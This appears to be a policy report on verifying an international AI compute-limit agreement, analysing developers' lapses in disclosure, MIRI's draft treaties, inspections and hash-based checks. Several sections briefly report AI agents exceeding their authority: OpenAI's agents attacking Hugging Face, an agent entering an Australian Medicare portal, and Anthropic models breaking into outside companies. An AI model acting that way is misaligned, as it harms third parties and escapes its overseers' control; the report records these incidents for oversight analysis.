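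Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes the company as calling any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought that Google might not have finished its safety tests. Or it might have had a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users, since it was still calling this version a "preview". Neither explanation would matter under a limit on compute, but unfinished tests would be a serious failure under an agreement that required tests before release.

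The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) opened with a note that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". In the version updated on 9 May, the opening note no longer included this promise. Google may have delivered the report by then, or dropped the plan. A verifier that had saved both versions could have asked Google which of these had happened.

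Google's longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came out in late June. In it, Google wrote that the model had made significant gains in some dangerous capabilities but had not reached any of the company's critical levels. Two months later, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over the delay. As Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025), Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

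For almost five months, Google did not disclose that outside testing had taken place, though this would have reassured its critics. In Milgrom's model, a party with good news discloses it, but a press office may decline a question because nobody has cleared an answer. Google's silence was poor evidence that there had been no outside testing.

Google's reply did not give the date of the institute's test, and the June report cannot show what Google knew in March. In the first week, a verifier should have asked Google in confidence when it finished each dangerous-capability test and what it found. Google said it had tested the model before launch, so it should have had the answers ready. A slow or partial answer would have supported Bankston's first explanation.

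The two sides also disagreed about when the report was due. Nolan treats the June report as months late because the public could use the model in March. Google had tied the report to general availability, a later stage than the preview. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Without a definition like this, a verifier cannot tell whether a document is late.

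Google's later record suggests haste or a change of schedule more than a lasting move away from publishing safety documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 3 Pro dated 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks, came out the same month.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced in April 2025 that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI had published a safety evaluation for GPT-4o, an earlier model in the same line, so it was departing from its own practice. But it was probably not breaking the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the existing state of the art.

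OpenAI's explanation is plausible, partly because it published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini that same week. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found some risks, though below the company's threshold for withholding a model. Outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. The explanation would also be easy to abuse, since a developer could leave any model undocumented by releasing a stronger one beside it.

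In May some of the missing results appeared on a new OpenAI website, the Safety Evaluations Hub. According to VentureBeat (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 on a test of refusing harmful requests. On an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, it scored only 0.23, worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini. None of the results VentureBeat lists concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A verifier should have asked OpenAI for those results in particular. It should also have saved a copy of the website, because OpenAI regularly updates its tests, according to Fortune (2025).

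xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the date given in Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). A week later there was still no card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, adds that xAI had not published one for earlier versions either. It had therefore kept to its own past practice while departing from the industry's and from the Seoul commitments, which it had signed.

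xAI did not answer Nolan's questions. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the missing report "reckless". According to Futurism, Marks also argued that Google and OpenAI had at least tested their models before release and documented what they found, and that xAI had not.

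xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared in August. It is dated 20 August, six weeks after the model's launch, but that is the date of the last update, and the first version may be slightly older. With safeguards removed, the version of Grok 4 sold to businesses scored 60% on a virology test and the consumer version scored 71%, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI called biology the area of highest concern and said it had added filters against requests for help with biological weapons. It judged the overall risk of misuse to be low.

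xAI published these results even though a developer might want to hide them, which counts against deliberate concealment. The delay could have ordinary causes. In the week of the launch, xAI was dealing with an earlier version of Grok that had praised Hitler. The card also follows a risk framework that xAI published in August, so in July the company may not yet have decided what a card should contain.

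The card doesn't settle the disagreement between Marks and Hendrycks, because xAI gave no dates for its tests or filters. A verifier should have asked in July for the test logs and the date the filters went live. xAI has since documented new models more promptly. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November.

Google, OpenAI and xAI all departed from normal disclosure within about four months, and Meta's model card for Llama 4 was as thin as Google's first one. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the cause was pressure to be first. Nolan and Kahn also mention the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. Either cause would have affected every American developer at once, so each departure is weaker evidence of non-cooperation.

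### Training-data summaries in Europe

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that by 4 March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, no leading developer had published the training-data summary that European law requires. They name OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Blankvoort and colleagues also assessed five summaries that other developers had published. Four passed, including those for the Swiss public model Apertus and the AI platform Hugging Face's SmolLM. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

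They quote no explanation from the companies, but presume that the companies were using a legal grey area, because the European Commission could not yet enforce the duty. Some developers had published a paragraph or two about their data in other documents and may have considered that enough. The o3 entry in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is one general sentence about data from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. xAI's description of Grok 4's data is much the same. Neither company names a dataset or a web domain, though a completed European template would include both.

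Haste can't explain a seven-month delay when small research teams managed to write summaries. The transition period for older models is a better explanation. It covers Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4.1, which both came out in November 2025.

The episode is hard to classify because copyright lawsuits and competition remain plausible causes. The companies were probably concealing something, but they had reason to conceal where their data came from, which has no bearing on whether a training run was too large. A verifier could easily mistake that kind of concealment for an attempt to hide an oversized run.

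A verifier should have asked each developer which models it had put on the European market since the duty began, and which parts of the template it could not complete. Any company could answer the first question without helping a claimant. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026, so the grey area can excuse a missing summary only for a limited time. A company that still has no summary for a model released since August 2025 now risks a fine as well as criticism, so it presumably has a stronger reason for its silence than it needed in March.

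### Control over what evaluators publish

When Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that, as late as 5 October, both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations.

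Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

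By these accounts, Anthropic's position is harder to defend than OpenAI's. A right to approve reports is editorial control, and Amodei's promise made no exception for new evaluators. OpenAI had already said in September that companies should be able to protect sensitive information, so its redactions are consistent with its pledge.

Both companies were still negotiating, and negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. The companies said they worried that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would still let evaluators see the evidence, which suggests the fear of leaks was real.

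The worry is also only a partial excuse. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so a verifier should have asked for the contract clauses on publication. The verifier should also have asked whether Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, counts as new.

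In an earlier investigation, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Disorganised records or reluctance to share them could explain the gaps. OpenAI did fill them, and the evaluators praised the access it eventually gave.

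METR and Redwood said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed from the report. They also said they had made some drafting and redaction decisions to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators after an incident. Their statement is still the best available evidence about the redactions, but a verifier should remember that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften what they say about a developer.

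### Late notice of an incident

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal, and told the Australian government on 10 September. It waited between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would apply only to a report to California, but if the same deadline had applied here, OpenAI could have been on time or more than three weeks late.

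Developers often report incidents late because they detect them late. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The break-ins had happened months earlier, so a verifier that measured the delay from when they occurred would have judged Anthropic far too harshly.

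That explanation can't cover the weeks after OpenAI knew about the incident. The company may have needed that time to establish what the agent had done, whether it had reached anyone's records, and which authority to tell. To check this, the verifier should ask for the times in the incident log when OpenAI received the first alert, understood whose system the agent had entered, and decided to notify the government. Extensive investigative work between the first two times would support the innocent explanation, but a long gap between the last two would need explaining.

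### A change announced in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, had long worried that advanced AI could escape human control. In November 2018 it stopped publishing its results by default because it feared that open publication could speed up progress towards dangerous AI. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quotes MIRI's director, Nate Soares, as writing that most results would "remain internal-only" unless the institute explicitly decided to release them.

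This was a large departure from both of the usual baselines, MIRI's own past practice and that of a field whose researchers routinely post their papers online. It was also much easier to judge than any of the episodes above. MIRI gave the date, scope and reason before anyone had noticed a gap, and it applied the policy to most of its research, which a group hiding one result would not have needed to do.

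A verifier could still learn almost nothing from the announcement, because a group doing research that an agreement had banned could have published the same statement. The verifier would have needed to see a random sample of the unpublished results in confidence. It could also have checked whether the results MIRI released were the harmless ones, as the stated policy implied, or the flattering ones.

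### Eight innocent causes

The table lists the innocent causes that these episodes and the earlier record suggest, with the evidence that would support each one and the evidence that would point to concealment.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that the cause is real | Evidence that points towards concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Evaluators' contracts | The developer gives the same fact in confidence, and cares less as the model ages | It refuses in confidence too, or withholds facts that no rival could use |
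| Litigation | European training-data summaries | The missing items match the claims in a case the developer can name | The gaps began before the case or outlast it |
| Security | Google's fear of data poisoning | The withheld detail would help an attacker | Similar companies publish the same detail without harm |
| Safety | MIRI's policy | A written rule covers all results of that kind | Only the unfavourable results are missing |
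| Haste | Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps Grok 4 | Test logs predate the launch, and the next card is on time | There are no logs, or each card is later than the last |
| Reorganisation | GPT-4.1's scores on a new website | The information turns up elsewhere, or unrelated documents are late too | One sensitive item has vanished and everything around it is intact |
| Government orders | Export controls on Anthropic's models | A government confirms the order, and other companies change at the same time | The government denies it, or the change came first |
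| Fear of spying | Talks about embedded evaluators | The developer proposes precautions and then allows access | It rejects every precaution the verifier offers |

When a developer may be withholding information because it fears competitors or spies, the best test is to offer it confidentiality. This works less well when the cause may be litigation, because a court can order a company to hand over its documents. A company facing a copyright suit may not want to put anything in writing, even to a discreet verifier. Letting an inspector read the records on the company's premises would avoid that problem.

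Fear of spying is reasonable. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, cites FBI officials who say China has run an aggressive campaign to steal American companies' trade secrets. A company that takes this threat seriously should be tightening its security everywhere, including in its hiring and computer systems. If it cites spying only when it is asked to accept an inspection, the verifier has reason to doubt the explanation.

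Government orders are the hardest cause to check, because the company may not be free to mention them. In June 2026 the American government effectively took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, according to Fortune (2026). That order became public, but in August the administration told technology companies that it would not publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, Semafor reports. A company could therefore change what it discloses to follow rules that outsiders cannot read.

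In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The refusal led to fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. American pressure, a tight schedule or a dispute over terms could explain it. At about the same time Anthropic promised wide-ranging access to a group that had investigated OpenAI's incidents, so it was not avoiding outsiders altogether. A verifier would have to ask both governments as well as the company, and would learn nothing if the American government refused to comment.

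Haste is the easiest innocent cause to confirm, but only afterwards. In April 2025 nobody could have known that Google's next major model would arrive with its model card on time. A verifier that has to decide sooner should ask for something the developer would already have if it were merely late, such as a draft or the raw test results. For example, xAI could have sent its virology scores in July without writing a model card.

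Finding an innocent cause does not clear a developer. A company that has broken an agreement also has competitors, lawsuits and overworked staff, and its lawyers can truthfully cite all of them. Once the verifier confirms such a cause, it should give the developer's silence less weight and look for a second source on the fact in question. Britain's institute, for example, could be that source for Google's claim about outside testing.

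## Writing the baseline into an agreement and acting on a departure

The most detailed draft rules for dealing with a suspected breach come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that stopped publishing most of its own research in 2018. MIRI has written two versions of a treaty, one of which Scher and colleagues there published as a paper. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI calls the numbers in the website version guesses and admits that its writers are not well versed in international law.

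Neither version includes a baseline of past disclosures, but both include many of the steps a verifier would need after a departure from one, and drafters could add the rest.

### Listing what to declare in confidence

Both versions require developers to report a training run whether or not they ever release the model. The requirement would therefore cover internal models, about which developers normally publish almost nothing.

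Parties must also give the verifier a register of their chip clusters. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for the first register and require an update at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. A party must also announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. The verifier can compare these records with a developer's declared operations, because a large run needs either many chips or a long time.

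The list must be precise about what counts. In the invented case, a developer that complied had used 6 × 10^23 operations, within the limit of 10^24. But Scher and colleagues treat any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which they limit to 10^23 operations. If the developer had started from an older model, the same run would have used six times the limit. A declaration should therefore name the starting model as well as the number of operations.

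A longer list gives a dishonest developer more statements to keep consistent, but it also produces more innocent mistakes. If a complying developer had an independent 5% chance of missing each item in a quarter, it would miss at least one of five items in 23% of quarters, and at least one of 20 items in 64%. For a limit on compute, five items would probably be enough: the starting model, the total operations including experiments, the dates, the facility and the chips.

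Scher and colleagues leave the list open, so the verifier can ask for any additional document about a run. This is useful when something unexpected turns up, but a developer has a better excuse for refusing an unlisted document than for leaving out a listed one.

The two versions also differ on who can see the declarations. In the website version, the agency keeps declared runs secret unless it decides that one violates the treaty. Scher and colleagues would share all declarations with the United States and China, despite companies' fear of rivals, because they expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis.

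### Fixing the baseline at signature

A baseline is still useful for disclosures that remain voluntary, such as published test results. The parties could attach a dated list to the agreement, showing what each developer published in the years before it was signed. Each government should confirm the list in writing. In 1975, the United States could not rely on its list of Soviet test ranges because the list was unconfirmed.

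A permanent list would become outdated, but updating it every year would reward developers for gradually disclosing less. Scher and colleagues plan a review conference every three years, which would be a reasonable time to revise the list. A developer's silence would then count as normal only after the parties had discussed it.

Security measures need a baseline too. Both drafts borrow the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment that impedes verification by "national technical means", but they leave out its exemption for current practices. They define these means to include cyber and signals capabilities as well as satellites. Companies routinely encrypt traffic between their data centres, which impedes foreign signals intelligence, so a hostile government could call the encryption concealment.

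A general exemption for current practices would repeat the problem of 1972, when nobody wrote down what those practices were. The parties could instead list ordinary security measures, such as encryption and access controls, and discuss any new measure that blocks a method of verification. A baseline of normal secrecy would be especially useful here because every developer has good reasons to use security measures.

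The ban on concealment would not require a company to keep publishing system cards, because it protects remote sensing, which does not depend on what companies publish. If the parties want to regulate publication, they need a separate clause.

### Requiring notice and reasons

The 14-day notice for chip transfers could be a model for changes in disclosure. A developer planning to stop publishing an item would tell its government, which would tell the verifier. Although the verifier must approve chip transfers, it should not have to approve these changes. Requiring approval would give an international body control over what a company publishes, which few governments would accept. Notice is enough if the developer also offers the item in confidence.

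If developers explained each departure on a form with fixed categories, such as litigation, security or competition, the verifier could count how often each reason is given and notice when several developers change their practices at the same time. Categories alone are easy to abuse, so the developer should add one fact that the verifier can check, such as a court case number or the date of a security incident.

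Some changes can't wait 14 days. A court may order a company to remove a document immediately, for example, so the rule should allow same-day notice in such cases.

### Asking for clarification

If an item is missing and no notice has arrived, the verifier should ask about it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, any party may raise a concern about an "ambiguous situation" as well as a suspected violation. The other government must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify within five days. According to *Article XI Dispute Resolution* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and MIRI chose five because digital developments can spread quickly.

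A short deadline makes sense when a training run may be under way. If 16 H100 chips need two years to reach the limit, 1,000 would need about 12 days, so most of a prohibited run could take place during a ten-day wait. If the model is already on sale, a few more days would matter little to the verifier. A good rule would allow five days for records that should already exist, and longer for anything the developer has to prepare.

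The request goes to a government, so the five days must include the time the government needs to get an answer from the company. Without a national law that compels companies to reply, a government could miss the deadline even if it wanted to cooperate.

The verifier should ask for one named item without revealing its own methods. It should also keep the exchange private at first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1975. Scher and colleagues propose sending every concern simultaneously to the government concerned, the head of the technical body, and the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. This prevents two parties from settling a serious matter privately, but it may discourage them from raising small ones.

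The draft sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and the party that raised the concern can only ask the council for help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could either presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a substantive violation or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Defining it as procedural is easier to justify, because the council can establish that a reply is late without deciding what the developer was hiding.

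Baker and colleagues also write that if an answer leaves the matter unclear, a verifier could concentrate its checks on the organisation or site in question, then ask for more intrusive access. The developer's own employees would read the records first, and the verifier's staff would read them only if that failed.

In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the developer turn off some or all of its AI clusters. This would stop a violation in progress on those clusters, but would achieve nothing if the prohibited run had already finished or was taking place elsewhere. It would also have a high economic cost and be a disproportionate response to a missing figure.

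### Proving one fact and keeping the rest secret

To enforce a limit of 10^24 operations, the verifier needs to know only whether a run stayed below the limit, not how many operations it took. If a developer could prove this without revealing the number, rivals could not use it to estimate how good the developer's methods are, and the lawyers' letter would lose its main justification.

One method relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash. A check based on what Baker and colleagues call partial re-execution could work like this:

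1. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals. It sends the verifier a hash of each snapshot, the training code and the data.
2. After the run, the verifier chooses some of the intervals at random.
3. The developer loads the relevant files onto a small cluster that both sides have secured.
4. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training for those intervals, and compares the results with the next snapshots.
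5. The cluster reports only whether everything matched.

If a developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, a verifier that checks 60 of them has a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^60). The verifier does not have to repeat the whole run.

This shows that the developer described its declared work truthfully, but not that it declared all of its work, so the verifier also needs to account for the chips' time. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about seven days for 6 × 10^23 operations and 35 days for 3 × 10^24. If power meters show that the cluster was busy for 35 days and the developer has declared seven days of work, the developer has to explain the other 28.

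Confidential computing could provide similar evidence from inside the chips. It uses security features that shield data while a chip processes it and can certify which program ran. Baker and colleagues note that a test could report a single yes or no, whereas a large model's weights may take up terabytes. They also estimate that keeping the data a model processes for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, so expense would be a poor reason for not keeping these records.

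These methods are not ready for use between rival governments. Repeating a computation does not always give the same result, because chips may add numbers in a different order. Baker and colleagues give the example of a format that cannot hold a number above 127. Adding 50 to 127 gives 127, and subtracting 50 then leaves 77. If the chip combines the 50 and the −50 first, the answer is 127. An honest developer could therefore fail an exact comparison, but a looser comparison would leave room for cheating.

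A dishonest developer might also design code or data to fool a partial check. Each government would worry that the other had tampered with the chips or the measuring devices. Someone still has to build the secured clusters, the sensors and the tamper-proof enclosures. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress on these problems.

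Scher and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate, made a year earlier, that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in monitoring that could withstand covert tampering by a state. They knew of no significant progress since that estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) still describes the methods for monitoring known facilities as unfinished.

Until the technology is ready, the verifier can offer simpler options. An inspector could read the training logs on the developer's premises without copying them. With the developer's permission, a regulator that already holds the figure could confirm that it is below the limit. A cloud provider could supply the number of chip hours. Each option requires trusting somebody, and a developer may have a fair objection to any of them. But if it rejects them all and proposes nothing else, far fewer innocent explanations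 remain. Under the disclosure-cost model, its refusal is then stronger evidence against it, because it had less to lose by answering.

### Deciding whether to inspect

Both MIRI drafts provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires a government to grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave it. A party can face at most 20 inspections a year, and inspectors may report only what is relevant to the treaty. Scher and colleagues keep all these rules but change who decides.

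| Question | Website version | Paper by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| What vote approves an inspection? | A majority | Consensus |
| What vote changes the limit of 20? | A majority | Consensus |
| Who sees declarations of training runs? | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The agency, the United States and China |
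| What if nobody responds to a declared run? | It counts as approved after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | It cannot start without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Who interviews researchers? | The agency | The United States and China; the researcher's own government may supervise |

The voting rule is the most important difference. Under the consensus rule, China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory, so the two countries with the most advanced AI would be the hardest to inspect. In the website version, eight of the 15 members could approve an inspection over the objection of the country to be inspected. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

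A good argument for the consensus rule is that neither country would be likely to sign an agreement that let other governments send inspectors to its military sites by majority vote. But the draft by Scher and colleagues also allows a party to take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The party does not need a prior vote, although it should normally try sanctions and other measures first. A government that could not get an inspection approved might therefore turn to these much more dangerous actions.

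The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled its inspections, has a better rule. An inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. But no member made such a request in the convention's first 25 years, so a good voting rule does not guarantee that governments will use it.

Inspectors arriving within 24 hours would find a large cluster still in place, because nobody can move thousands of chips unnoticed in a day. But a developer can delete logs in minutes and send a model's weights to another building over a network. This is another reason to collect hashes during training. Once the verifier holds a file's hash from March, the developer can't replace that file in June without anyone noticing.

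### Whether a departure is "credible information"

Both drafts allow a challenge inspection only "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". They define dangerous AI activities as those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence, including prohibited training and undeclared clusters, but they do not define credible information.

A departure on its own should not meet this standard. A figure missing from a document does not show whether any prohibited activity took place. Inspectors also need to know where to look. Under both drafts, they would already be monitoring the declared facilities, so a challenge inspection would mostly be useful at other sites, and a gap in a system card does not identify one.

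The earlier calculation supports this view. With its assumed numbers, about eight of every nine inspections ordered after a missed declaration would be of developers that were complying. The probability of a breach rose to 75% when a cloud provider's records contradicted the developer's declarations, and inspectors could also use those records to decide where to go.

A party could argue that the standard should be lower because the possible harm is so great. Even a 10% chance that someone is building a catastrophically dangerous system might justify an intrusive visit. That argument is reasonable when the missing item is a compulsory declaration about a specific large cluster. It is much weaker when the missing item is a public test result, since the developer probably has a commercial reason for withholding it and the verifier can first ask to see it in confidence.

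The drafts already provide a suitable response to a departure. An "ambiguous situation" is enough for a party to request clarification, and if the reply does not resolve the matter, that party may ask for an inspection. Drafters could define credible information so that a departure counts towards it only when the verifier has asked about the departure, has offered a confidential way to answer, and has separate evidence pointing to a site.

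### Making a finding

After an inspection, or a refusal of one, the council has to decide whether a party has broken the agreement. Two international cases show what judges have been willing to conclude when one side holds the evidence.

In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which decided the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control prevents other states from collecting direct evidence, so the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inference left no room for reasonable doubt.

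Albania had been watching the channel closely, and naval experts whom the court sent to the coast found that Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. From this evidence, the court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships.

In the same case, the court asked Britain for the navy's orders for the ships' passage, which might have shown whether Britain intended it as a threat. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The court did not hold the refusal against Britain, and judged the passage by what the ships had done.

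The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) went further in *Canada – Aircraft* (1999). Brazil had complained that Canada was illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for details of a state agency's financing of a sale to an American airline. Canada refused, partly because it thought the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were inadequate.

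The Appellate Body ruled that WTO members have a duty to answer such requests, and that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal, meaning it may conclude that the missing evidence would have harmed the side withholding it. But the panel had decided that Brazil had not done enough to justify an adverse inference, and the Appellate Body let that decision stand. It added that it might well have drawn the inference itself, and that Brazil was free to bring another complaint.

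The invented developer's refusal is closer to Canada's than to Britain's, because Canada was also protecting commercial information. Under the WTO ruling, a council could take the refusal into account but would not have to. But the *Corfu Channel* standard of proof is very demanding, and even the 75% probability produced by a missed declaration and contradictory chip records leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt. That probability would justify an inspection but not a finding of breach.

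An agreement could set limits in advance on the adverse inferences the council may draw when a party withholds information. The council could draw one only if the party had a duty to supply the information, had received a specific request for it, and had rejected a confidential way to answer. The council would also need independent evidence, and could infer only what the missing information would have shown. For example, if a developer withheld the compute figure for one run, the council might infer that this run exceeded the limit, but not that the developer was running a secret programme elsewhere.

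Scher and colleagues list possible consequences, including extra monitoring, the surrender of AI hardware and sanctions, but do not set a standard of proof. Because council decisions require consensus, the council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. In practice, each government would reach its own conclusion from the shared information.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier facing ambiguous evidence could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. This would deter a series of small, unclear violations. But if the evidence were only a missed declaration, the verifier would usually be penalising a complying developer. A fixed, modest penalty for the late declaration would be fairer, because it would not depend on a guess about what else the developer had done.

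### Projects that no baseline covers

A government could run a prohibited project in a building that no known developer uses. The country's AI companies would keep publishing the same system cards and filing the same declarations. Those disclosures would be equally likely with or without the project (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they would not help a verifier tell whether it exists.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. Such a building has unusually large cooling equipment for its size, but at 1,000 chips the equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and, on the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about four months.

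Power records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about as much as 100 chips use. Millions of ordinary commercial buildings have similar demand. With at most 20 inspections a year in each country, a verifier could not find hidden clusters by trial and error.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure is based on the assumption that nobody is hiding the building. If a government tried to hide one, they could not rule out a secret facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

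Chip records are a better starting point, because a few companies make nearly all AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counted to the companies that own them. They think many of the remaining 4.5 million are also traceable, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, the verifier would only have to find chips made before the agreement took effect. That is still difficult, because a million chips could supply thousands of small clusters.

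The other source is people, and *If Anyone Builds It* proposes that the agency interview researchers and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. Scher and colleagues would not monitor whereabouts, and would let a researcher's own government supervise the interview. Supervision may protect researchers from mistreatment, but few would reveal a secret state project with an official from their own government in the room.

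Both drafts therefore protect informants who report hidden chips, secret data centres or false declarations. The protection covers employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and their families. Governments must not retaliate, contracts that forbid such reports are void, and parties must offer informants asylum.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in a secret project and how loyal they are. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63% with 100 people but only 18% with 20. A state would also choose its most loyal staff, so the chances could be much lower.

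A verifier might notice if researchers disappeared from public view. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that the number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. If several dozen of these people left their companies and stopped publishing, as nuclear physicists did in the 1940s, the verifier would have a reason to look for them. A project that recruited unknown graduates would not leave this trace.

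### Reducing secrecy instead

Another approach is to make secrecy less normal. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has called on developers to publish more evidence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed measures that would also reduce secrecy, and "Plan A" in the AI 2040 scenario includes greater openness.

Greater openness would make departures more informative. Because 11 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index withhold their training compute, a refusal to disclose it can barely raise a 2% prior. If 12 of the 13 published the figure, a refusal could have a likelihood ratio as high as 13 and raise the same prior to 21%. Public figures would also help journalists, governments outside the agreement, and others who have no access to confidential declarations.

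The strongest objection to publishing compute figures is commercial, because a company that publishes before its competitors gets nothing in return. Voluntary appeals will probably change little, at least among the largest developers. A law could require every company in its jurisdiction to publish at once, but American companies would object to disclosing figures that Chinese companies could keep secret. An international agreement could solve this by binding companies in both countries.

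Published figures may also be false, and the public can't check them against training logs. Openness without checks could make an industry look more trustworthy than it is. It wouldn't expose a hidden state project either, since such a project would publish nothing under any rule.

Some information should stay secret for safety reasons. Scher and colleagues would prohibit conducting or publishing research that makes powerful AI much cheaper to train, so a developer that published its training methods in full could violate their agreement. Publishing the number of operations used in training would be much less risky. Companies could therefore publish quantities, dates and test results, and show code and data only to the verifier.

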